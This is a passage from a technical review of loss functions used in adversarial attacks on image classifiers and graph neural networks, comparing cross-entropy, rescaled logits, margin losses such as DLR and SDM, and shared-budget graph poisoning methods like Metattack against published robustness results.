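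One remedy they tried was to divide the logits by a constant before computing the loss. The other, which generally worked better, was to run a targeted attack towards the second most likely class, while still counting any error as a success. This avoids the problem because the new label starts with a low probability, where the derivative of the logarithm is close to 1.

The next table shows the share of images classified correctly with and without the second remedy, for a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale.

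| Dataset and network | FGSM | FGSM with remedy | PGD | PGD with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network with batch normalisation | 28.7% | 9.9% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.02% | 0% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 49.7% | 45.5% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 11.3% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 19.8% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The FGSM columns somewhat exaggerate the benefit. Lee and Chandrakasan applied the remedy only to images on which the original attack had failed, so accuracy could only go down. A second attempt of any kind would have found some extra errors. For PGD, they controlled for this by giving the original attack as many random starts as the combined attack had attempts. The PGD improvements are smaller but better evidence that the remedy itself works.

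Penalising large weights during training reduced the effect, as their explanation predicts. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the remedy lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.7 points without the penalty and by 4.5 points with it. Under PGD, the reductions were 0.9 and 0.2 points.

### Choosing the scale

Dividing the logits by too little leaves the rounding problem in place, while dividing them by too much shrinks the gradient again. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the best value in between. Suppose the attack multiplies every logit by c before computing the cross-entropy loss. While the label is still the model's top class, the part of the gradient that narrows its lead over the strongest rival has the coefficient

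c(1 − p),

where p is now the label's probability after the multiplication. If c is very large, p is almost 1 and the second factor vanishes. If c is close to zero, the first factor does. Yu and colleagues choose the c that makes the product largest, because a rounding error of a given size then does the least damage. With two classes, the best c gives the label a lead of about 1.28 and a probability of about 0.78, however confident the model was originally. The attack recalculates c at every step, since the logits change as the image does.

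Once the prediction has changed, 1 − p is no longer small. A large c then strengthens the gradient, but if c is too large, the label's probability rounds to zero. Yu and colleagues calculate that this happens when the label's scaled logit is about 17 below the top one in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 below in 32-bit and 744 below in 64-bit. In a targeted attack, the two problems occur in the reverse order, so a small 1 − p becomes a problem only after the attack has succeeded. Yu and colleagues analysed both kinds of attack but tested only the untargeted kind.

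The table compares their method with plain cross-entropy and with an earlier version from 2023, which always scales the lead to 1. All three used 100 steps of PGD. The last column gives the accuracy under AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Lead scaled to 1 | Best c | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
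| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-100 | 33.09% | 29.32% | 29.28% | 28.86% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 93.69% | 93.63% | 93.62% | 92.71% |

On the first network, the one Croce and Hein studied, rescaling removed almost all of the error. On the other networks in the study, it lowered accuracy by between 0.04 and 3.8 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from rescaling itself. Choosing the best c at each step, instead of scaling the lead to 1, lowered accuracy further by at most about 0.2 points, and it was very slightly worse on the two ImageNet networks.

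Yu and colleagues take the improvement across many networks as evidence that rounding errors are a general weakness of cross-entropy. Their explanation is convincing for the first network but less so for the rest. If a model gives the label a probability of 0.99, 1 − p is still accurate to about one part in 100,000 in single precision. An error that small could change the derivative's sign only for the few pixels where its exact value is almost zero.

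The smaller gains may also arise because, with more than two classes, rescaling the logits changes the direction of the exact gradient. The gradient combines a push towards each rival class, weighted by that class's probability. For the logits (4, 2, 0) with the first class as the label, the second class gets 7.4 times as much weight as the third. Dividing the logits by 4 reduces this to 1.6 times, and doubling them increases it to 55 times. A rescaled loss is therefore no longer a function of the original p alone, and the attack may improve because it concentrates on different rivals. Running the unscaled loss in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two explanations, because it reduces the rounding error without changing the exact gradient.

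### Where each label starts

The choice between the oracle target and the pseudo-label target matters here because it determines the starting value of p. The pseudo-label has the highest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so its p starts at 1/K or more. On the clean input, the cross-entropy gradient is therefore at most K times as long as the raw-probability gradient. If the model gives its prediction more than half the probability, it is less than twice as long. If p falls below 1/K during the attack, another class must have a higher probability, so the attack has already changed the prediction.

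The probability p of the true label has no such lower limit when the input is misclassified. At least one other class is as probable, so p can't exceed 0.5 and may be close to zero. Suppose a model outputs the logits (4, 2, 0) for an image of the third class. With the oracle target, the derivative is 0.984 for the logarithm and 0.016 for the raw probability. With the pseudo-label target, which is the first class, the derivatives are 0.133 and 0.115. Using the logarithm instead of the raw probability therefore makes the derivative 63 times larger with the true label but changes it very little with the predicted one.

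With the true label, cross-entropy thus produces its strongest gradients on images that the model already gets wrong, where the attacker has nothing to gain. The raw-probability loss produces very weak gradients on the same images. Cross-entropy's strong gradients are harmless if the attack handles each image separately, but not if several images have to share one perturbation.

Rounding also affects the two targets differently. If a model is extremely confident in a wrong prediction, the gradient for the pseudo-label rounds to zero under either loss, and the attack leaves the image unchanged. The cross-entropy gradient for the true label is close to full strength on the same image. Rounding therefore lowers both the flip rate s and the repair rate r (defined in the second section) of a pseudo-label attack. An evaluator who measures a low r on an overconfident model might conclude that its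 errors are hard to repair, when in fact the attack failed to change those images. Repeating the measurement with rescaled logits would distinguish these two explanations.

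## Losses that compare the label with its strongest rival

An untargeted attack changes the prediction only when another class scores higher than the label. The cross-entropy and raw-probability losses depend only on the label's own probability, which can fall a long way and still be the highest. A margin loss instead compares the label with its strongest rival, the highest-scoring other class.

### A label can fall and still lead

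*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, both made with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Prediction | correct | wrong |

The first version has the higher cross-entropy, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy selects it over the second, even though only the second fools the network. In the first, the other nine classes share the remaining probability fairly evenly, so none overtakes the label. In the second, one class has most of the remaining probability and does overtake it.

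With K classes, the network must predict the label if the label's probability is above 1/2, and can't if it is below 1/K. Between these values, the label's probability alone doesn't determine whether the network predicts it. This range covers cross-entropy losses from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes, and extends to 6.91 for 1,000 classes. With two classes, the range disappears. This ambiguity should matter most for adversarially trained networks, because an attack on an undefended network can usually push the label's probability far below 1/K.

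Liu, Hu and colleagues measured how often PGD fails despite reaching a higher loss than a successful attack. They attacked six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, found images on which PGD with cross-entropy failed and another attack succeeded, and compared the losses of the two altered versions. They put the frequency of these high-loss failures at 1.5% to 3%. On one network, an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss succeeded on 190 images where PGD had failed. The cross-entropy loss of PGD's versions was higher by 0.105 on average, but it may not have been higher on all 190, so the true frequency may be somewhat lower.

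Margin attacks also miss some images. On another network in the same study, only the margin attack succeeded on 1.57% of the images, and only PGD succeeded on 1.84%. Comparing the label with its strongest rival corrects one fault of cross-entropy, but it doesn't strengthen every attack that uses this comparison.

### Three ways to measure the margin

Let y be the label to push away from, and let z_max and p_max be the highest logit and the highest probability among the other classes. The simplest margin loss is the logit margin, which Carlini and Wagner used in targeted form:

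z_max − z_y.

The strongest rival's logit minus the logit of label y is positive exactly when the model predicts something other than y. The derivative of this loss is always 1 for the rival's logit and −1 for the label's, whereas the derivative of cross-entropy shrinks when the model is very confident in y. However, the loss ignores every class except y and the current rival, even though another class might be easier to reach and the rival can change from one step to the next.

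Croce and Hein objected that a defender could still disrupt the logit margin by multiplying the logits by an extreme constant. Their alternative is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

(z_max − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits of all the classes. Multiplying all the logits by the same number, or adding the same number to each, leaves this ratio unchanged. It needs at least three classes.

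The third option is the probability margin, which Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, used for their attack:

p_max − p_y.

Because softmax divides by a sum over all the classes, this loss also depends on classes other than the label and its rival. But when the label's probability is close to 1, the gradient of the loss becomes very small and can round to zero, as it does with cross-entropy.

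All three losses correctly rank the two images above. The logit margin rises from −0.40 for the first version to 0.50 for the second, DLR from −0.36 to 0.13, and the probability margin from −0.10 to 0.23.

A loss affects an attack with sign steps only through the relative weights it gives the logits. The next table lists these weights for the logits (4, 2, 0), with the first class as the label. A positive weight means the attack tries to raise that logit. Each row is scaled so that its largest weight is 1.

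| Loss | Label | Strongest rival | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or raw probability | −1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Probability margin | −1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Logit margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The probability margin is a compromise between cross-entropy and the logit margin. While the label is more probable than its strongest rival, the loss slightly raises the scores of all the other classes too, but this effect shrinks to zero as the two probabilities become equal.

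DLR behaves differently because its denominator also depends on the image. While the label leads, let u be its lead over the second class divided by its lead over the third. DLR raises the second class with weight 1, lowers the label with weight 1 − u, and lowers the third class with weight u. Near the boundary, u is close to 0, and DLR acts like the logit margin. If the second and third classes are almost tied, u is close to 1, so the attack mainly separates those two and barely lowers the label.

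### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives a decade ago, in a setting quite unlike PGD. Their attacks were targeted, the networks had no defence, and there was no fixed budget. For each image they minimised

distance from the clean image + c · f,

where f is zero or less once the model predicts the target class. They searched for the best constant c in 20 rounds and ran the Adam optimiser for 10,000 steps in each. The table shows their main results for 1,000 attacks on MNIST. The ranking on CIFAR-10 was the same.

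| Objective, applied to the target class | Success, random target | Mean distance | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| Probability margin | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| Probability margin, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| Raw probability, up to 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| Logarithm of the probability, second form | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| Logit margin | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
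| Logit margin, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

The formula for the fifth objective contains a misprint, since it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The mean distances cover only successful attacks, so the probability margin's 3.22 is an average over the easier cases.

The four objectives that use logits or logarithms always succeeded, while the three that use plain probabilities often failed. Comparing the target with its rival didn't help when the comparison used probabilities. The logit margin performed best overall, and Carlini and Wagner chose it for their attacks. They also added a setting, κ, for how far the target must lead before the attack stops.

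They attribute the failures to the constant c. A target class typically starts with almost no probability, so the gradient of its raw probability is only about a millionth at the clean image. The gradient grows to about a half near the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the attack is far too large later. For the raw-probability objective, the average c found by the search was about a million.

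Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst objective and apply the same explanation to it, but neither claim fits their results well. Attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, although their changes were about 25% larger than those made using the logit margin. The logarithm also keeps the gradient strong when the target's probability is low, as the previous section showed.

These results are weak evidence about how probability margins perform in PGD. Sign steps discard the gradient's length, so there is no constant c to balance. An untargeted attack on a correctly classified image also starts with a label that has a high probability, whereas a targeted attack starts with a target that has almost none. The probability margin failed on more than half of the random targets here, but it became one of the strongest losses eight years later.

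### Margins against cross-entropy

Croce and Hein compared three of these losses on 43 networks designed to resist per-pixel attacks. Under their Auto-PGD attack, average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit margin and 48.5% with DLR. Under the best version of ordinary PGD, the logit margin and DLR were almost equal, at 50.4% and 50.5%. DLR's advantage was mainly in avoiding bad failures, since on individual networks the logit margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. With Euclidean budgets, the losses differed only slightly.

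Untargeted DLR also misses some adversarial examples. To find more of them, Croce and Hein ran a targeted version of DLR towards each of the nine incorrect classes with the highest scores on the clean image. On CIFAR and ImageNet networks, this lowered robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, typically by 1 to 3 points but by more than 12 in one case. The targeted attack had nine runs of 100 steps per image and the untargeted one only five, so part of the gain may come from the extra steps. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually better. AutoAttack uses the targeted version.

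Xie and colleagues tested the probability margin on 29 of the most robust networks on a public leaderboard. The table gives robust accuracy for the first network they list for each dataset. The first five rows use ordinary PGD, and every attack except AutoAttack took 100 steps.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.98% | 48.19% | 59.47% |
| DLR | 72.03% | 43.93% | 59.80% |
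| Logit margin | 71.94% | 43.90% | 59.31% |
| Probability margin | 71.76% | 43.66% | 57.97% |
| Rescaled cross-entropy | 71.25% | 43.03% | 57.58% |
| Logit margin, two stages | 71.14% | 42.86% | 57.42% |
| Probability margin, two stages | 71.10% | 42.83% | 57.35% |
| AutoAttack | 71.10% | 42.68% | 57.26% |

With ordinary PGD, the probability margin beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all 29 networks. Its lead over the best of those three was largest on ImageNet, where it averaged 1.2 points. DLR and the logit margin did poorly there, and DLR was weaker than cross-entropy on eight of the eleven ImageNet networks. With 1,000 classes, several rivals may be about equally close to the label, so an attack that concentrates on one can easily pick a poor one. Near-ties between the second and third classes would also shrink DLR's gradient on the label's logit.

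However, that comparison by Xie and colleagues leaves out rescaled cross-entropy, the 2023 method from the previous section that scales the label's lead to 1. In their own results, rescaled cross-entropy was stronger than the probability margin under ordinary PGD on 28 of the 29 networks. Rescaling also shifts weight between the rivals, so an attack can benefit from weighting them better without using an explicit margin.

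Xie and colleagues' full method, the Probability Margin Attack, has two stages. The first uses only one of the two terms, p_max or −p_y, and the second uses the whole margin. They found that a single run worked best, with 25 of its 100 steps in the first stage. According to their formula, a single run uses −p_y in those steps, which with sign steps is equivalent to cross-entropy. The attack therefore starts by lowering the label's probability and then switches to raising the strongest rival's probability relative to it.

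The two stages lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than ordinary PGD did on the same loss. This gain can't be attributed to the staging alone, because the method also starts each stage with large steps and gradually shortens them. An earlier attack used the same two-stage procedure with logits. Switching from logits to probabilities improved it by at most 0.55 points and often by less than 0.1, so the type of margin makes little difference once an attack has these other improvements.

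The full method came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every network, in about 3% of its running time. With targeted runs added, it was stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by up to 0.15 points, in a quarter of AutoAttack's time. Targeting particular classes evidently finds some errors that an attack on the strongest rival misses.

### SDM's changing loss

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) also aims to maximise the probability margin. Liu, Hu and colleagues argue that directly using this margin as the loss tends to trap the attack at a poor local optimum, so SDM works towards it through a series of losses. The attack normally has five stages, each starting where the previous one ended. When the step budget is large, it repeats the whole cycle several times.

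The first stage uses the raw-probability loss, −p_y. For each later stage n, let p₍ₙ₎ be the n-th highest probability of all the classes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Difference Maximization*, an earlier paper on the same method, give the loss while the attack has not yet succeeded as

(p_max − p_y) / (p_max − p₍ₙ₎ + 10⁻¹⁰).

At this point the numerator is negative, so the attack can raise the loss by narrowing the label's lead or widening the rival's lead over the n-th class. Lowering the third, fourth and fifth classes in turn is meant to leave more probability for the strongest rival. After the attack succeeds, the loss switches to a denominator that shrinks as the rival's lead over the n-th class grows, so widening that lead still raises the loss.

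This addresses the problem in the first pair of images, where too many classes shared the probability that the label had lost. But if the rival is barely ahead of the n-th class, the denominator is small and the loss depends mostly on separating those two, which can divert the attack from reducing the label's lead over the rival. For the logits (4, 2, 0), the third stage gives 7.4 times as much weight to the rival's lead over the third class as to the label's lead over the rival.

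In their 2026 experiments, Liu, Hu and colleagues gave each attack 500 steps against four adversarially trained versions of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. All the attacks used the true label. The average error rates were:

| Attack | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 50.1% |
| Logit margin | 52.5% |
| SDM | 54.3% |
| AutoAttack | 54.6% |

SDM leads PGD by about 5 points and Auto-PGD by 4, but leads the much older logit margin by only 1.8. The Auto-PGD results closely track PGD's, so Auto-PGD presumably used cross-entropy. The 2025 paper tested Auto-PGD separately with cross-entropy and DLR, and SDM led the cross-entropy version by 2.8 points on average and the DLR version by 1.6. Neither paper compares SDM with the Probability Margin Attack or rescaled cross-entropy, which are closer competitors.

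Across eight networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM was 0.25 points behind AutoAttack while using 15% to 20% of the computation. On an ImageNet network, it was 0.2 points behind and took 3 hours, compared with AutoAttack's 112. Replacing the Auto-PGD part of AutoAttack with SDM raised the average error rate by 0.4 points, so the two attacks succeed on slightly different images.

SDM's advantage depends on the budget. On one CIFAR-10 network, it beat Auto-PGD by 1.5 points at a budget of 8 but was 0.3 points behind at 16 and slightly behind at 20 and 24. The paper's text says SDM was best at every budget, but its own results contradict this. Losing the advantage at larger budgets would make sense if SDM mainly helps by avoiding high-loss failures, because a larger budget lets cross-entropy push the label's probability below 1/K, where some other class must be more probable.

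### Where SDM's gain comes from

SDM takes sign steps, so its first stage follows the same path as PGD with cross-entropy, apart from rounding. Any advantage over PGD from the same starting point must therefore come from the later stages or from rounding differences.

Neither paper includes an experiment that removes a stage or uses cross-entropy in the first stage. The closest experiment splits ten steps either into two stages of five or into five stages of two. The table compares its average error rates with those of the 500-step attacks on the same eight networks.

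| Attack | Steps | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| SDM, two stages | 10 | 63.8% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 500 | 64.4% |
| SDM, five stages | 10 | 67.2% |
| Logit margin | 500 | 67.2% |
| SDM, five stages repeated four times | 500 | 68.8% |

Five stages were 3.4 points better than two, although the paper's text gives the difference as 4.54. The five-stage attack also beat 500 steps of PGD with only four steps in its first two stages. That is good evidence that the later stages help, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the five-stage version also spent fewer steps on the first loss. With 20 steps, ten stages were no better than five.

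The two-stage version did no better than PGD, which is surprising because its second stage should already use the probability margin. While the label is the most probable class, its strongest rival is the second most probable, so p_max and p₍₂₎ are equal. The denominator is then 10⁻¹⁰, and the loss is the probability margin multiplied by ten billion, a factor that doesn't affect sign steps.

Rounding may explain this, though here it would weaken the attack. If the code differentiates the denominator too, the gradient for the rival contains two terms of about 10¹⁹ when the label leads by 0.1. They should cancel and leave a useful term of about 10¹⁰, but single precision keeps only about seven digits, so the useful term can disappear. The push on the label would remain, and the second stage would repeat the first. If so, SDM doesn't effectively compare the label with its rival until the third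 stage. Repeating the test in 64-bit arithmetic would check this, because 64-bit numbers keep about 16 digits, enough to preserve the useful term.

### When the strongest rival is the true class

Nearly all of these experiments used the true label as the target. With the predicted label as the target, a margin loss behaves differently on images that the model already misclassifies. The predicted label is then a wrong class, and its strongest rival may be the true class. If it is, the attack pushes the image directly towards being classified correctly.

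In the two-pixel example, where the model mistakes a dog for a cat, dog is the strongest rival. The logit margin's gradient, (−4, 3), has the same signs as the cross-entropy gradient, so it leads to the same correction. The two losses agree because only two classes are strong, so increasing the cross-entropy also mainly raises dog.

The losses differ more when several classes are close in probability. Suppose the model gives its wrong prediction a probability of 0.40 and the other three classes 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The table shows what share of the upward push on the other three classes' logits goes to the true class.

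| Loss | True class ranks second | True class ranks third |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50% | 33% |
| Probability margin | 92% | 6% |
| Logit margin | 100% | 0% |
| DLR | 100% | none, pushes it down |

A margin loss therefore makes a repair more likely if the true class ranks second and less likely if it ranks lower. Its overall effect on the repair rate depends on how often each case occurs. If a model is right 80% of the time and has the true class in its top two 92% of the time, the true class is the strongest rival for 12 of every 20 errors. For this model, a margin loss could easily produce more repairs than cross-entropy. It would also flip more correct predictions, so the attacker might still gain overall.

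Xie and colleagues used predicted labels in one experiment, on a million captioned web images without class labels. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the prediction, and called the share of unchanged predictions "relative robustness". For the five ImageNet networks they tested, relative robustness was above 59% on ImageNet's test images but below 19% on the web images. The probability-margin attack gave values 3.6 to 11.9 percentage points lower than PGD with cross-entropy did.

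This shows that the margin attack changes more predictions, but it may not cause more errors, because changing a wrong prediction to the correct one also counts as a success. The large drop on web images is also hard to interpret. Many of these images may not show anything from the 1,000 classes, and a prediction with little support in the image is probably easy to change.

Targeted margin attacks have the same problem. AutoAttack runs a targeted attack toward each of the nine highest-scoring classes other than the label. On a ten-class dataset, those are all the other classes, so if an attacker uses the predicted label, one of the runs for every misclassified image targets the true class.

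The attacker can sometimes avoid correcting a wrong prediction by choosing among targets. If several runs change the prediction, the attacker can submit the image whose new class had the lowest probability on the clean input. Any of these images causes an error if the original prediction was right, but if it was wrong, that image is the least likely to be classified correctly, provided that the model's ranking of the other classes is informative.

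## One budget shared across many inputs or models

In most of the attacks so far, each input had its own perturbation budget. An attack with sign steps then discards the length of the gradient, so the raw-probability loss and cross-entropy lead to the same altered input. That no longer holds when one perturbation has to change the predictions for several inputs, because the attacker adds up their gradients and inputs with longer gradients count more.

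### Adding up gradients

Suppose an attacker wants a single perturbation that lowers the label's probability on three inputs. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the gradients of the total loss are:

- raw probability: −(∇p₁ + ∇p₂ + ∇p₃)
- cross-entropy: −(∇p₁/p₁ + ∇p₂/p₂ + ∇p₃/p₃)

Although dividing one gradient by p leaves its direction unchanged, a sum generally changes direction when each of its terms is divided by a different number.

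Suppose there are two classes, and the label's probability p is 0.05, 0.55 and 0.98 on three inputs. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the label's logit on each input, using the single-input derivatives 1 − p and p(1 − p).

| Label's probability | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | already wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | barely right | 0.45 | 0.25 |
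| 0.98 | confidently right | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Cross-entropy puts two-thirds of the total push on the first input, where the attacker can gain nothing more, while the raw probability puts 79% on the second, where a small change can flip the prediction.

The two losses can even lead to steps of opposite sign. Suppose raising one shared pixel lowers the label's logit on the first input, raises it by the same amount on the second, and has no effect on the third. With cross-entropy, the value of this change is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, so the attack raises the pixel. With the raw probability, the value is 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20, so the attack lowers it.

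An ordinary evaluation on a batch of images avoids this problem, even if the code sums the losses, because each image has its own perturbation. The problem arises in image segmentation and graphs, where one change can affect many predictions.

### One edge budget for a whole graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Nodes usually also have features, such as the words in the paper. In node classification, a model predicts a label for every node, such as the paper's topic, given labels for only a few. Cora-ML, a standard citation network, has 2,810 papers, 7,981 citations and seven topics. Researchers typically give the model the labels of 10% of the papers.

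The usual classifier is a graph neural network, which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. The best-known type, the graph convolutional network (GCN), commonly does this twice, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two links away. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for one paper by adding or removing a citation of another.

The perturbation budget limits the total number of edges the attacker can add or remove. A budget of 5% allows about 400 changes in Cora-ML, and the attacker must decide how to spread them over the whole network.

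An edge either exists or doesn't, so the attacker can't change it by a small amount. A common method still represents each pair of nodes by a number, 1 if they share an edge and 0 if they don't, and computes the derivative of the total loss with respect to that number. The attacker adds a missing edge if its derivative is positive and removes an existing one if its derivative is negative, starting with the derivative that is largest in absolute value. Multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant doesn't change which edges the attacker picks, but giving some nodes more weight than others does.

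### Where each loss spends the budget

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks that use the true label of every node and leave the network's weights fixed. On large graphs, the cross-entropy loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same. In some runs with a budget of 1%, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its clean level, although the loss kept rising. The attack was changing edges around nodes that the network already misclassified.

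They argue that a loss for a shared budget should have no gradient on nodes that are already misclassified and, among the correctly classified ones, should push hardest on those closest to the decision boundary. They prove that a greedy attack with such a loss causes the most errors possible, assuming that the attacked nodes don't share neighbourhoods and that a node with a larger margin takes at least as many edge changes to misclassify as one with a smaller margin. Under these assumptions, replacing a node in the attacker's plan with one that needs fewer edge changes never reduces the number of errors. The first assumption is most plausible for a small budget on a large graph, where the attacked nodes tend to be far apart.

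Cross-entropy lacks the first property. The logit margin lacks both because it weights every node equally. Some attacks set the margin to zero once a node is misclassified, which adds the first property but not the second. In the worst case, an attack with this clipped margin uses its whole budget on nodes the model classifies confidently, without flipping any of them.

Geisler and colleagues propose two alternatives. Masked cross-entropy averages the usual loss over only those nodes that are still correct. The tanh margin is

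tanh(z_max − z_y),

which is the logit margin passed through the tanh function. This function compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. It is steep near zero and almost flat far from zero, so the loss pushes hard only on nodes near the boundary. The next table shows how each loss would divide its push among the three inputs above.

| Loss | p = 0.05 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
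| Cross-entropy | 67% | 32% | 1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Logit margin | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Logit margin, clipped | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Tanh margin | 1% | 99% | 0.2% |
| Raw probability | 15% | 79% | 6% |

Geisler and colleagues did not include the raw probability among the seven losses they tested, but it is closely related to the tanh margin. With two classes, p = (1 + tanh(m/2))/2, where m is the label's logit minus the other class's logit, so the raw-probability loss is a tanh margin with a gentler slope.

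Their results for a GCN on Cora-ML show how much the choice matters. The network classified 82.7% of nodes correctly before any attack, and the table shows its accuracy after a greedy attack and after a graph version of PGD.

| Loss | Greedy, 1% of edges | Greedy, 10% | PGD, 1% | PGD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.4% | 73.6% | 81.5% | 72.0% |
| Logit margin | 81.3% | 69.6% | 81.6% | 73.3% |
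| Logit margin, clipped | 81.4% | 70.9% | 81.8% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 79.5% | 64.1% | 80.8% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 80.1% | 65.3% | 79.7% | 66.2% |

In the greedy attack, masking the cross-entropy loss more than doubled the damage at both budgets. In PGD, masking helped only slightly at 1% and weakened the attack at 10%, while the tanh margin remained effective.

Geisler and colleagues trace this difference to how PGD enforces the budget. PGD gives each possible edge change a probability between 0 and 1. If the sum of these probabilities exceeds the budget after a gradient step, PGD subtracts the same amount from all of them. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy stops raising the probabilities of the edge changes that caused the error, but PGD keeps subtracting from them. Eventually the node is classified correctly again, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin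 still has a gradient for a node that has just crossed the decision boundary, which helps keep the node misclassified.

The tanh margin isn't always the best choice. Geisler and colleagues also tested defended networks on graphs they had altered to fool an ordinary GCN. With PGD and a budget of 25%, three defended networks kept 68% to 69% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, but 72% to 74% with the tanh margin. Pushing a node far past the ordinary network's boundary wastes budget against that network, but may be necessary to cross the boundary of a more robust one.

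With a large budget, the attacker also has less reason to concentrate on nodes near the decision boundary, since it can flip nodes classified with high confidence too. On arXiv, a citation network with 169,000 papers, a logit margin that flattens smoothly once the prediction flips did slightly better than the tanh margin at budgets above 7.5%.

### Replacing the missing labels

An attacker rarely has the label of every node. Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann, in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, assume an attacker who has only the classifier's training labels. Their attack, Metattack, alters the graph before the classifier is trained. It trains a substitute network on the labelled nodes and differentiates the attack loss through the entire training run to estimate how each edge change would affect the trained network. It then makes the most damaging change,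 retrains the substitute from new random weights and repeats until the budget runs out.

The attack can measure its loss on the labelled nodes, since a network with a high error on its own training data will probably do badly on other data too. Or it can predict labels for the unlabelled nodes once, on the clean graph, and measure its loss on those nodes. The table shows the GCN's error rate after each attack.

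| Network | Clean | Labelled nodes, 5% of edges | Predicted labels, 5% | Labelled nodes, 10% | Predicted labels, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6% | 22.0% | 24.5% | 37.3% | 34.5% |
| CiteSeer | 28.5% | 30.3% | 34.6% | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| PolBlogs | 6.4% | 16.3% | 22.5% | 28.7% | 26.1% |

CiteSeer is another citation network, and PolBlogs is a network of political blogs with two classes. At a budget of 5%, predicted labels caused more errors on all three networks. At 10%, they did so only on CiteSeer. Across three types of classifier, including this one, predicted labels caused more errors in six of nine comparisons at 5% but in only three at 10%, with one tie. Covering the whole graph with imperfect labels therefore seems to help most when the budget is small.

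Later attacks have also used predicted labels in place of true ones. In *Attack by Unlearning*, the attacker adds nodes to a network and later demands their deletion, so that the procedure for removing their influence damages the classifier. The attacker uses predicted labels to plan both the classifier's normal performance before the deletion and the damage after it.

An attacker with no labels can't train a substitute this way. In *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Zhan and Pei (2021) instead sort the nodes into groups with spectral clustering and train a substitute on the group numbers. These numbers don't need to match the real classes, because an untargeted attack only needs some label to push each node away from.

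*Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) uses no labels. It trains a substitute model with a contrastive loss, which is low when a node has similar representations in two altered versions of the graph and different nodes have different representations. The attack makes the edge changes that raise this loss the most.

*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches by training a GCN on each attacked graph. All the attacks changed 5% of the edges.

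| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 85.3% | 73.9% | 95.0% |
| Random changes | 82.7% | 84.0% | 73.3% | 91.6% |
| Clustering | 82.7% | 84.9% | 73.4% | 87.7% |
| Contrastive loss | 81.2% | 84.8% | 72.4% | 88.2% |
| Metattack, predicted labels | 76.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% | 76.6% |

On the three citation networks, the two attacks without labels did little better than random changes, and on Cora-ML they did slightly worse. Label quality is only one possible reason. The clustering attack also does not link nodes with very different features, and Metattack has the further advantage of access to the list of nodes the victim will train on.

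### When the waste begins

An attacker who uses cross-entropy with true labels wastes some of the budget from the first step, because some nodes are wrong before the attack. On Cora-ML, this was true of 17% of the nodes that Geisler and colleagues tested. With the pseudo-label target, every node starts out "correct", since its label is the model's own prediction. Cross-entropy can waste the budget only after the first predictions have flipped. (If the attack retrains its substitute, a few borderline predictions may change by chance before then.)

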